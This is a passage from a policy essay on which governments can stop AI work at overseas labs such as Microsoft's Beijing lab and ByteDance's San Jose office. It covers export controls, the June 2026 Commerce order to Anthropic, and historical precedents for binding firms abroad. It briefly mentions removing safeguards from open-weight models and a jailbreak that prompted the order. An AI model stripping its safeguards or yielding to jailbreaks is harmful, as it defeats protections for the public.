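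What Chinese firms gain in California is harder to judge. The clearest gain is experience that their younger teams at home lack, although ByteDance might well have recruited Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind without a Californian lab. These firms also lose knowledge there. Jiang Lu, who left ByteDance for Apple, knew how a leading Chinese company built its video models.

### Other routes for the same knowledge

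Most of the knowledge an overseas lab passes on could reach the other country without the lab, and published research is the clearest example. Engineers everywhere learned about residual networks from the 2015 paper, and a Chinese company with no connection to Microsoft could use them as easily as Google did.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, which transfers finished abilities on a scale no lab could match. Much of this transfer now runs from China to the United States. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China reported that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy. They cited a model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, that could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five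 months earlier. Anyone with the weights can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Companies can also learn from a competitor's model without an employee in the other country, by asking it questions and training their own model on the answers. This is the student-and-teacher method of the 2018 reading paper, with the competitor's model as the teacher. The student in that paper had an easier task because it had access to the probability its teachers gave each answer and to their attention to each word, while an outside customer usually gets only text.

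According to the committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and networks of relay computers to collect American models' answers in this way. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on this practice. The fake accounts are good evidence that developers wanted the answers, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers contributed to the quality of Chinese models. The committees also have a political interest in describing that progress as stolen.

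Overseas labs matter most for spreading skills, because a downloaded model doesn't teach its users how to build the next one and a paper leaves out much of what its authors know. How much this affects an agreement on restraint depends on its terms. If two governments agreed not to release models with dangerous abilities, published weights would be a far bigger problem than any lab. If they agreed to stop research into better training methods, the main concern would be the people who know how to do that research. Microsoft's Beijing lab has about 200 such people, but more than 500 of its former members were already working for large Chinese technology companies ten years ago, and closing the lab would not bring them back.

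## Which government can give an overseas lab orders

The owner of an overseas lab and the owner's government mostly can't give orders to people who have left the lab. It is easier to give orders to people who still work there, but which government can do so depends on where the lab is, whose citizens they are, who pays them and what technology they use.

### Four ways to reach a lab

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's legal power over what happens on its soil, whoever does it. It is a state's strongest legal power because police can enforce it. If the Chinese government wanted to stop a project at Microsoft's Beijing lab, it could send officials to lock the doors and remove the computers without asking Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. The US government has the same power over ByteDance's office in San Jose. Congress has also used its authority over the American market against ByteDance,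 passing a 2024 law that made the company choose between selling TikTok's US business and having the app removed from American app stores.

Nationality jurisdiction is a state's legal power over its own citizens and companies wherever they are. For instance, China's criminal law applies to Chinese citizens abroad, and some US export rules bind American citizens who work in Beijing. A state can prosecute citizens who come home or seize their property there, but its police cannot arrest anyone in another country without that country's help. Jurisdiction over companies is also complicated because a firm usually runs a foreign site through a subsidiary registered under local law. That subsidiary normally counts as a company of the host state even if an American firm owns every share, though governments have argued about this for decades.

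A government that cannot give orders to a lab may still be able to give them to the company that owns it. Microsoft, which has its headquarters in the United States, sets the Beijing lab's budget, hires its staff and controls their access to its networks. An order to the parent company works for as long as the people in the lab depend on that company, so it no longer reaches researchers who resign.

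A government can also control a technology no matter who owns it. US export rules cover advanced American chips wherever they go, so a Singaporean company with no American staff may need Washington's permission to resell one. These controls are good at preventing further shipments but much worse at stopping people from using what they already have.

### Chips and rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to presume that it would refuse a licence to send high-performance AI chips to China. Since January 2026 it has considered some of them case by case, under strict conditions (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance under 21,000, a score that multiplies its speed by the length of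 the numbers it works on, and must read from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The rule depends on where the chip is going, so Microsoft would need a licence to send an H200 to its own lab in Beijing.

Chinese companies face a wider rule that also applies abroad. In May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China. The requirement covers "all destinations outside the United States". ByteDance's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but that does not exempt it, because the test is where the headquarters are.

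The requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which left some people unsure whether the original requirement still applied. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said they had needed licences all along, but it let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

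US export law restricts ByteDance's labs outside the United States more than those inside it. A chip that stays in an American data centre has not been exported, so ByteDance's San Jose staff can use processors that the company would need a licence to buy for Singapore.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that US export rules do not generally restrict this, because a customer who uses a chip over the internet does not receive it. A data centre in Southeast Asia that is free to buy advanced processors can therefore sell time on them to a company in China. BIS has read its powers this way in advisory opinions since 2009, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing by the Washington think tank IAPS. The briefing estimates that renting gives China at least 60 percent more compute in 2026. That estimate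 relies on reports of how much Chinese firms rent, and those firms have no reason to publish the figures.

BIS tightened its rules on the chips in such data centres in November 2026, and the Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate the renting of those chips too. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted by 30 July. The office of Senator McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the example that Commerce could require a licence when a Chinese firm rents a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). But Freshfields notes that the bill leaves BIS to decide which items and customers to restrict, and describes remote access as use by a foreign person from somewhere other than where the chip is. A Chinese citizen in San Jose who logs in to machines in Virginia might fit that description, while an American colleague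 doing the same would not.

### Limits on people, money and data

US export rules apply even inside American offices, where sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague counts as a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. For everyone else, BIS treats the technology as exported to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The same test applies abroad. If Microsoft shows controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen in Vancouver, that can count as sending it to China, but a Chinese colleague who has become a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. Moving researchers out of Beijing therefore puts them out of reach of Chinese police and, as they gain permanent residence elsewhere, frees Microsoft from some export rules.

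Deemed export rules have a limited effect on AI research because they cover only controlled technology, which includes the design of advanced chips but not most methods of training a model. They don't cover published information. An engineer who uses an Nvidia chip doesn't learn how to make one. So ByteDance could need a licence to teach a Chinese employee in San Jose about chip design, but it usually wouldn't need one for that employee to work on better training methods.

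The AI Diffusion Rule briefly made model weights an exception by putting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on the control list. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, while BIS describes it as unenforced. The difference has little practical effect because no general licence requirement for weights applies in late 2026.

A separate set of rules limits what "US persons" may support. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies formed under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence for certain activities even if no American product is involved, including work on weapons of mass destruction, support for foreign military intelligence, and help for some advanced chip factories in China. The rules therefore cover an American researcher at Microsoft's Beijing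 lab and a Chinese researcher at ByteDance in San Jose. They do not cover a Chinese citizen in Beijing who works for a Chinese-registered subsidiary of Microsoft. Since May 2025 BIS has warned that the rules can apply to training an AI model for weapons or military intelligence, but training an ordinary commercial model is not a listed activity.

On 29 January 2025, two days after the success of DeepSeek-R1 caused a slump in American technology shares, Senator Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have barred US persons from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, banned trade in AI technology between the two countries and stopped American investment in Chinese AI. Critics thought the import ban might make downloading a Chinese model a crime. The bill would in effect have closed Microsoft's lab, as Hawley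 had demanded a year earlier.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. If it does not pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Hawley would have to introduce it again.

Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred US persons from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and have required them to report investments when the training compute is above 10^23 FLOP. A Chinese-registered subsidiary of an American firm can count as a Chinese company under these rules. The rules exempt money that a parent sends its subsidiary to continue work already under way when they took effect, which should protect most of what Microsoft's Beijing lab does. The exemption might no longer apply if the lab started to train much larger models than before.

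The Treasury rules are also an example of an order to a parent company. An American firm must take all reasonable steps to prevent a foreign company it controls from making an investment that the firm itself could not make, and the government penalises the firm if it does not. In December 2025 Congress put the investment programme into statute and told the Treasury to write new regulations.

The Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, limits access from China to large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data. The limits start at 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric data, and 10,000 for health records. Microsoft can give employees in Beijing access to bulk health records only if it meets specified security requirements. The rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person, so it also binds ByteDance's San Jose office,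 which would have to keep such data from colleagues in Beijing. The rule could stop a lab from training a medical model on American patients' records, but it does not limit the size of the models a lab trains.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies mainly has a legal effect on sales to the Pentagon. Alibaba is on the list but can still hire researchers for its Qwen models in California, though some Americans may be less willing to work for a listed company or do business with it. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted an updated list that included Alibaba and Baidu and withdrew it about an hour later, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws List of Chinese Firms Linked to Military* (2026). On 8 June it added both companies and the car maker BYD, reports CISTEC, a Japanese centre that monitors trade controls. Alibaba sued the Pentagon over the listing, according to a June 2026 trade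 bulletin from the Shenzhen government. A week later the same bulletin reported that Alibaba and its US subsidiary had signed a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, so American prosecutors could get terms from the parent as well as its US subsidiary.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Until 2026, US export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. On 12 June that year, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

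The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

Commerce did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likeliest source. Under that act, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent these "is informed" letters to chip suppliers about particular Chinese customers. They take effect immediately, with no public consultation. The June order's breadth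 was new, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

It is doubtful that the law stretches that far. Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might have been controlling. Model weights fit export law best, but people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on weights would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce could instead argue that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. But according to the essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a user who has not yet asked for such an answer has only potential access to it, which BIS has said does not count as a release. The broadest theory is that any use of the model from abroad is an export. If so, it is hard to see why the House needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act five months earlier.

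On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later Commerce lifted the rest of the order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the episode a major change in how the United States controls frontier AI, and criticises the repeated changes of course.

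On the day that Commerce eased the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, without receiving a letter, and waited until July for approval to release the model generally. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of another export order makes such requests hard to refuse. The think tank persistently criticizes the Trump administration, but OpenAI's announcement confirms the request. Weeks earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary" arrangement for frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration has not published the details. In October, Conner still could not tell in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the arrangement covered or whether it stopped companies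 from sharing models with foreign governments.

Speed matters most to an overseas lab. Washington can cut foreign staff off from a named American model in an evening, wherever they work. If the model had been Microsoft's, the order would have applied to the Chinese researchers in Beijing and to those who had moved to Vancouver. But it would not have stopped the Beijing researchers from training their own model on machines in China. Export law also gives the Commerce Department no obvious way to stop Americans from training a model at home, since doing so exports nothing.

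### What Beijing can order

China has no general AI law either. Its legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A new article in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI and supervise its security, but sets no detailed duties for companies. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the Chinese public and exclude research that a company has not released. Chinese officials often get what they want from companies by talking to them. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked with ByteDance, Alibaba and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

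China's closest equivalent to US export controls on AI is a catalogue of technologies. As the commerce ministry explains in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited and need a licence for those listed as restricted. They can export anything else without a licence but must register the contracts. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology, which is central to the app, to the catalogue. This gave Beijing a say in any sale.

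On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export controls, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Companies would need permission to deploy a model abroad if it contained restricted technology, but not to serve foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface. ByteDance could therefore go on selling access to its models.

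Two of the proposed exemptions matter to overseas labs. Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would get simpler licences, which should help ByteDance in Singapore. The controls would not cover technology already public through papers or open-source releases, which should help Microsoft. The catalogue covers technology that leaves China, whoever owns it, so on the face of it Microsoft could need a Chinese licence to send unpublished work from its Beijing lab to Redmond.

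The consultation closed on 15 November. Companies have had to register certain transfers out of the country since the day the ministry announced the proposals, so Beijing is already collecting information about them.

Chinese data law would hinder an American inspection. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. If Washington told Microsoft to prove that no large training run was under way in Beijing, Microsoft could describe the lab's work in general terms, but it might need China's permission to hand over the computer logs. The National Intelligence Law also obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so American officials might doubt the logs even if Microsoft produced them.

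China also has laws against complying with foreign laws. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and those harmed as a result can sue. On 5 August 2026 the government used this law to put seven American firms on its retaliation list in response to US restrictions on Chinese goods, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). Two weeks later China's justice ministry used newer regulations, which cover foreign jurisdiction it considers improper, against the European Union's cross-border inquiries into the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to the Shenzhen bulletin. A demand by American officials for a Chinese company's records about its AI training would be quite similar to those inquiries.

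These laws put Microsoft at legal risk only when the two governments disagree. If Washington and Beijing both agreed to a pause, Beijing would have no reason to punish Microsoft for carrying it out. But if Washington accused Beijing of breaking the agreement and ordered Microsoft to shut down its lab's work, obeying could be an offence in China.

Beijing is more willing to accept foreign authority over Chinese companies abroad than its laws against sanctions suggest. In August 2026 it released a plan to help Chinese technology companies, including AI labs, comply with the laws of the countries where they operate, according to a podcast by Trivium China. ByteDance's staff in San Jose would therefore be following Chinese policy, at least in general, if they obeyed an American order.

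China can also stop its citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security, under its exit and entry law. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States, and soon afterwards The Information reported that DeepSeek was restricting some employees' travel. The officials gave guidance and did not announce a ban, and neither report suggests a rule for everyone in the field. Microsoft did move engineers out of China in 2024, but a travel limit would take effect at once and make it much harder for Washington to get researchers out of Beijing just before a treaty came into force.

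### A six-month pause at four sites

Suppose Washington and Beijing promise each other that for six months nobody under their authority will train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Both intend to keep the promise, and each has made it binding on everyone in its own territory. To do that, the United States would need an act of Congress, or would have to rely on requests and contestable orders like those of June 2026. Who could then stop a forbidden training run at each of four labs?

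Such a run would not take many chips. At their rated speed, 64 Nvidia H100s could do it in six months, and they would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, so the run would more realistically need perhaps 150 to 200 chips. Chinese companies can buy the H200 under licence, and it does arithmetic about as fast as the H100. Export controls on chips would therefore not prevent a run of this size, though they might prevent one a hundred times larger.

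| Site | Who can stop the work on the spot | Who can stop it through the parent company | Who cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Beijing | China, by territorial jurisdiction | The United States, by an order to Microsoft. It also has nationality jurisdiction over any Americans on the staff | The United States, if the staff ignore Microsoft or resign |
| ByteDance, San Jose | The United States, by territorial jurisdiction | China, by an order to ByteDance in Beijing. It also has nationality jurisdiction over Chinese citizens on the staff | China, if the staff ignore ByteDance or resign |
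| Microsoft, Vancouver | Canada, by territorial jurisdiction, if it has a law to apply | The United States, by an order to Microsoft, helped by export rules on the technology used there | China, except through its own citizens |
| ByteDance, Singapore | Singapore, by territorial jurisdiction, if it has a law to apply | China, by an order to ByteDance in Beijing | The United States, which can refuse new chips but not switch off installed ones |

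Microsoft could obey an American order within hours by closing the Beijing researchers' accounts and stopping their projects. That would end a training run on Microsoft's machines outside China. If the chips were in the Beijing building, the staff could in principle keep the run going until someone turned off the power, and only Microsoft's local managers or the Chinese authorities could do that. China could act alone, but the US government would have to rely on China's account of what happened inside, because Chinese law restricts what Microsoft may show to foreign investigators.

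The governments' positions are reversed at ByteDance's San Jose office, except that American officials could take what they learned to an open court. There may be no training run there to stop, because the staff can contribute to a model that trains elsewhere. If the data centre were in China, Beijing could shut it down whatever happened in California. Washington could stop the San Jose staff from contributing, provided its law covered help with a forbidden run as well as the run itself. The existing rules on US persons already cover support, and everyone in the San Jose office counts as a US person.

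**Microsoft in Vancouver.** Canada has promised nothing in this example, and it would need a law that let it give the lab orders. Its government proposed an AI law in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The order would therefore have to come from Microsoft. That should work well, because the lab's researchers need the company's computing power and many depend on their jobs for the right to stay in Canada. Export rules would add some pressure, since Microsoft could need a licence to share controlled technology with staff who are still Chinese citizens. China could prosecute its citizens only if they returned.

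**ByteDance in Singapore.** Beijing would send its order through the company, and because Seed is centrally managed, staff in Singapore would probably get it quickly. The United States would have the most trouble here. It could refuse licences for new chips, but a six-month run uses chips that are already in place. BIS currently lets data-centre operators keep those running. If ByteDance rented the chips from an American cloud company, Washington could order that company to cut off the service, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. If a Singaporean or Malaysian firm owned the data centre, American officials would have to ask that country's government for help.

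## Earlier attempts to bind companies and citizens abroad

At each of the four sites in the example of a six-month pause, at least one government could not stop the work alone. Governments had this problem long before AI, when they tried to embargo communist countries and ban whole classes of weapons.

A government's promise can cover everyone on its territory, its citizens wherever they live, or every company that its own companies control. A US promise limited to its territory would cover ByteDance's San Jose office but not Microsoft's Beijing lab. Extending it to citizens would add any Americans on the Beijing staff. Only a promise based on corporate control would cover the whole lab, and host states have opposed that kind most strongly.

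### Fruehauf and the embargo on China

The United States embargoed trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. The Treasury's rules applied to any company in the world that Americans "owned or controlled", and violations were punishable by up to ten years in prison. An American-controlled company in Canada or France could therefore commit a crime under American law by making a sale to China that was legal in its own country.

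The Treasury avoided testing that claim in court. Instead, it warned the American shareholders that they would be liable and left them to restrain the subsidiary, according to Corcoran's *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation* (1968). This worked quietly for years. One Ontario sandpaper maker told an exporter that "it would be impossible for us to ship any goods to China". The Aluminium Company of Canada turned down a million-dollar Chinese order in 1958, during a recession. Canadian politicians seem to have known almost nothing about the rules until that year, which Corcoran considers a sign of how well the method worked.

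The method failed in France. The truck maker Berliet ordered 60 trailers from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Fruehauf, the American company that owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, told the French firm to cancel after US officials began investigating. Berliet refused to release the firm from the contract and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary for law students, Berliet provided 40 percent of Fruehauf-France's export business. Cancelling could have cost more than five million francs in damages, and more than 600 people would have lost their jobs if the company had collapsed.

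The company's French president, Raoul Massardy, resigned, and the French minority directors took the American ones to court. The Americans argued that judges had no right to overrule the majority on how to run the company. The commercial court disagreed and appointed a temporary administrator to complete the contract, and the Paris appeal court upheld the appointment in May 1965. Corcoran found no sign that Washington tried to prosecute the parent company.

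The French judges took control of the subsidiary away from its parent, Fruehauf, so they did not have to decide how far American law could reach. Fruehauf had obeyed the Treasury, but the embargo still failed because the company could no longer make its subsidiary comply.

A Chinese court or ministry could put a local manager in charge of Microsoft's Beijing lab in the same way, but it would gain less. Fruehauf-France had a factory and could build trailers without help from Detroit. Microsoft could close the lab's accounts, leaving the new manager with only the staff and whatever computers were in the building. But the staff would still know how to train models, and Chinese companies could supply the computing power.

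In December 1969 Washington gave foreign companies general permission to trade with China in non-strategic goods that were not of American origin, according to Corcoran's follow-up article, *The Trading with the Enemy Act*. The rules still defined foreign subsidiaries as subject to American jurisdiction, so a later government could withdraw the permission.

### The Soviet pipeline

In 1982 the United States made the same claim openly, against some of its closest allies. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European firms had contracts to supply compressors and turbines that used American technology. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan held Moscow responsible and restricted exports of American pipeline equipment. Commerce Department specialists thought the government would have to extend the controls to block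 or delay the project, according to a declassified paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended them to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign firms using American licences.

The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that Britain, West Germany, France and other members of the European Economic Community had indicated that they would not comply. Japan, which had a smaller deal at stake, seemed willing to. The French government went furthest and ordered Dresser (France), a subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser Industries, to deliver its compressors. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) defended Reagan's policy as tough and responsible, but acknowledged that the French order had renewed strains in the alliance.

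Dresser (France) had agreed to supply 21 compressors, using technology it had licensed from its parent in 1976. According to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984), its employees faced French penalties if they refused to deliver the compressors and American penalties if they delivered them. On 26 August the company shipped three compressors to Riga. Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order cutting the company off from American goods and technical data, and got one the same day. The department soon issued similar orders against another French firm and firms in Italy, Scotland and West Germany.

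Dresser asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the order. The judge refused, without deciding whether American law could bind a French company. On 13 November the administration lifted the controls, although Poland was still under martial law.

The case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a company is unable to comply or unwilling to. The administration's lawyers cited testimony that an American executive in the Dresser group could have ordered the French company to obey Washington and chose not to. They also accused the French company of encouraging France to issue its order. If they were right, the order was partly an excuse. An AI company that wanted to continue a profitable project during a pause could likewise welcome an order from its host state.

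The sanctions also had a practical weakness. Dresser (France) said it already had all the American technology it needed for the contract, so cutting off its supply could not stop the work. Some disputed this, but the argument is stronger for AI research, because a researcher who has learned to fix a failing training run cannot be made to give up the skill. Chips are more like the General Electric rotors that the Italian and Scottish firms used in their turbines, since a firm that needs more of them has to find a supplier.

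Appleton concedes that the sanctions made Washington's anger over Poland clear to the world, but calls them "an overwhelming failure" as a way of stopping the pipeline, partly because the Soviet Union could buy elsewhere or use its own smaller compressors. A pause that bound only American companies would have the same result.

### Which country a company belongs to

The Europeans' legal objection matters for any promise about companies. In their *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), the European Communities accepted that a state may regulate its own territory and nationals, but denied that a company registered in Europe became American because Americans owned it. They relied on a 1970 judgment in which the International Court of Justice gave most weight to where a company is incorporated and has its registered office. They also denied that American law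 follows American inventions, arguing that "goods and technology do not have any nationality."

The US Supreme Court had just given the Europeans some help. In June 1982 it held that a Japanese firm's wholly owned subsidiary in New York was an American company because it was incorporated there.

Appleton thinks the 1970 judgment was less clear-cut than the Europeans claimed, since the court also found that no absolute test was generally accepted. Lawyers have proposed at least four tests: where a company is incorporated, where it has its main office, who owns and controls it, and where it does most of its business. These tests give different results for ByteDance, whose parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, has its headquarters in Beijing, and has large American funds among its investors. A Chinese promise about "Chinese companies" would need to say which test applied, or Beijing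 could later say that ByteDance was not covered.

A test based on control also needs a threshold. The Treasury never properly defined "owned or controlled" in its China rules, though it reportedly thought a 40 percent stake could be enough if the other shares were widely scattered. By contrast, Americans held a majority of shares in the Aluminium Company of Canada, but there were thousands of them and none could have given the company an order. Current US chip rules partly avoid this problem by using where a company is headquartered as the test.

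France objected in 1965 and 1982 because Washington was imposing a policy that France did not share. An AI pause would be different if Washington and Beijing both agreed to it. Each could accept in the treaty that the other's companies must obey orders from home, and promise not to use its laws against foreign sanctions to block those orders. Canada and Singapore would not be parties to the treaty, and even friendly governments may resist. Britain, for example, passed a law in 1980 that let a minister stop people from complying with American demands for evidence. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) suggests that recent periods of harmony over sanctions between the United States and Europe may have been the exception.

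### Two weapons conventions

Weapons treaties mostly avoid disputes over corporate nationality by making each state responsible for what happens on its own soil. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" this work within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists this requirement among the treaty's key provisions.

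The last phrase probably would not cover an overseas lab, though it appears to. Control here means control by the state, for example over a military base abroad or land that its army occupies. Microsoft controls its Beijing lab, and owning shares in a company does not place the company's buildings under the American government's control. If the parties did read "control" to include shareholdings, they would return to the argument of 1982.

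Article IV does not mention citizens abroad. Later review conferences have urged parties to extend their laws to the acts of their citizens and companies anywhere, where their constitutions and international law allow it. A state that ignores this recommendation has not clearly broken the treaty. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues uses similar wording, so it leaves much the same gap.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is more exact. Article VII gives each state three duties:

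- It must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids, and must make this a crime.
- It must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control.
- It must extend its criminal law to forbidden acts by its own citizens anywhere in the world.

The duty concerning citizens covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. States do not have to prosecute their companies for conduct abroad or answer for those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The drafters left companies to the state where they operate.

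If an AI treaty copied Article VII, an American researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab who joined a forbidden training run would be committing a crime under both American and Chinese law. A Chinese colleague would be bound only by Chinese law, as would Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary. At ByteDance's San Jose office, a Chinese citizen would be bound by both countries' laws and an American only by US law. The clause would therefore also expose people working abroad to prosecution by their home government, which would matter most to those who hoped to return.

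The United States and China have joined both conventions, so they have already accepted this kind of clause. American law makes it a federal crime for a US national to make chemical weapons abroad. The wording is easier to agree on than a clause based on corporate control, because neither government has had to concede that the other may command companies on its soil.

The chemical convention has several advantages that an agreement between two countries would lack. Almost every state has joined it, so a company that moves forbidden work to a third country will usually find the same ban there. Article VII also requires parties to give one another legal assistance. Without that duty, China's data law would leave an American prosecutor little chance of obtaining computer logs from Beijing.

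The convention also requires companies to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors can visit the plants, compare quantities with the records and take samples. The biological convention has no formal verification system, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. Even inspectors with unusual powers can struggle. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed and deceived a UN disarmament commission and admitted to an offensive biological programme only in 1995, under heavy pressure.

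A limit on training compute is more like the chemical convention, because inspectors can count chips. Research into training methods is closer to biology, where a small team can do forbidden work with ordinary equipment and much of it looks like permitted work. It is probably even harder to inspect, because a weapons programme eventually has to produce something physical, while a better training method may be a few pages of code. Commerce officials in 1982 knew when the ship had sailed, but a researcher can send code abroad in seconds.

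Criminal law also needs a clear offence. Prosecutors could prosecute breaches of a 10^24 FLOP limit, at least if the records survived. It would be much harder to prove that someone in Beijing had knowingly improved a training method beyond what a treaty allowed, because the same experiment might have been meant to make a model safer. Governments could narrow the offence to taking part in a prohibited run, which would be easier to enforce but would leave out most of what people in overseas labs do.

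### Pledges by the companies

A company can avoid questions of jurisdiction by making a promise itself, since its management can give every site the same instruction. In May 2024, at the Seoul AI summit, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Microsoft signed, but Alibaba and ByteDance did not, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the first list. MLex (2025) reported that a February 2025 update added more Chinese firms, including the start-up MiniMax, but not Alibaba or ByteDance.

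The signers promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable and publish a safety framework. They would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. None of these companies' other pledges comes closer to a pause, although each company sets its own thresholds.

The Seoul text does not mention overseas labs. Its promises cover an organisation's models and make no exception for those built abroad, so they should cover a frontier model from Microsoft's Beijing lab. They would not cover a smaller model or research on training methods. If companies cannot publish some details, they should share them with trusted actors, including their "home governments", which the text defines by where a company has its headquarters. For Microsoft that is the US government, and nothing in the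 text requires the company to tell the Chinese government about its Beijing lab's work.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signers include Alibaba (China) Co. and Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, ByteDance's cloud business, but not Microsoft. The signers promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits and research frontier risks.

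Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the Seoul and Chinese commitments similar, in places word for word, and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The main difference is that only the Seoul commitments centre on red lines that companies should not cross. An institute under China's industry ministry backs the Chinese commitments. Singer argues that this gives them particular weight in China, where earlier work by the same alliance led to regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

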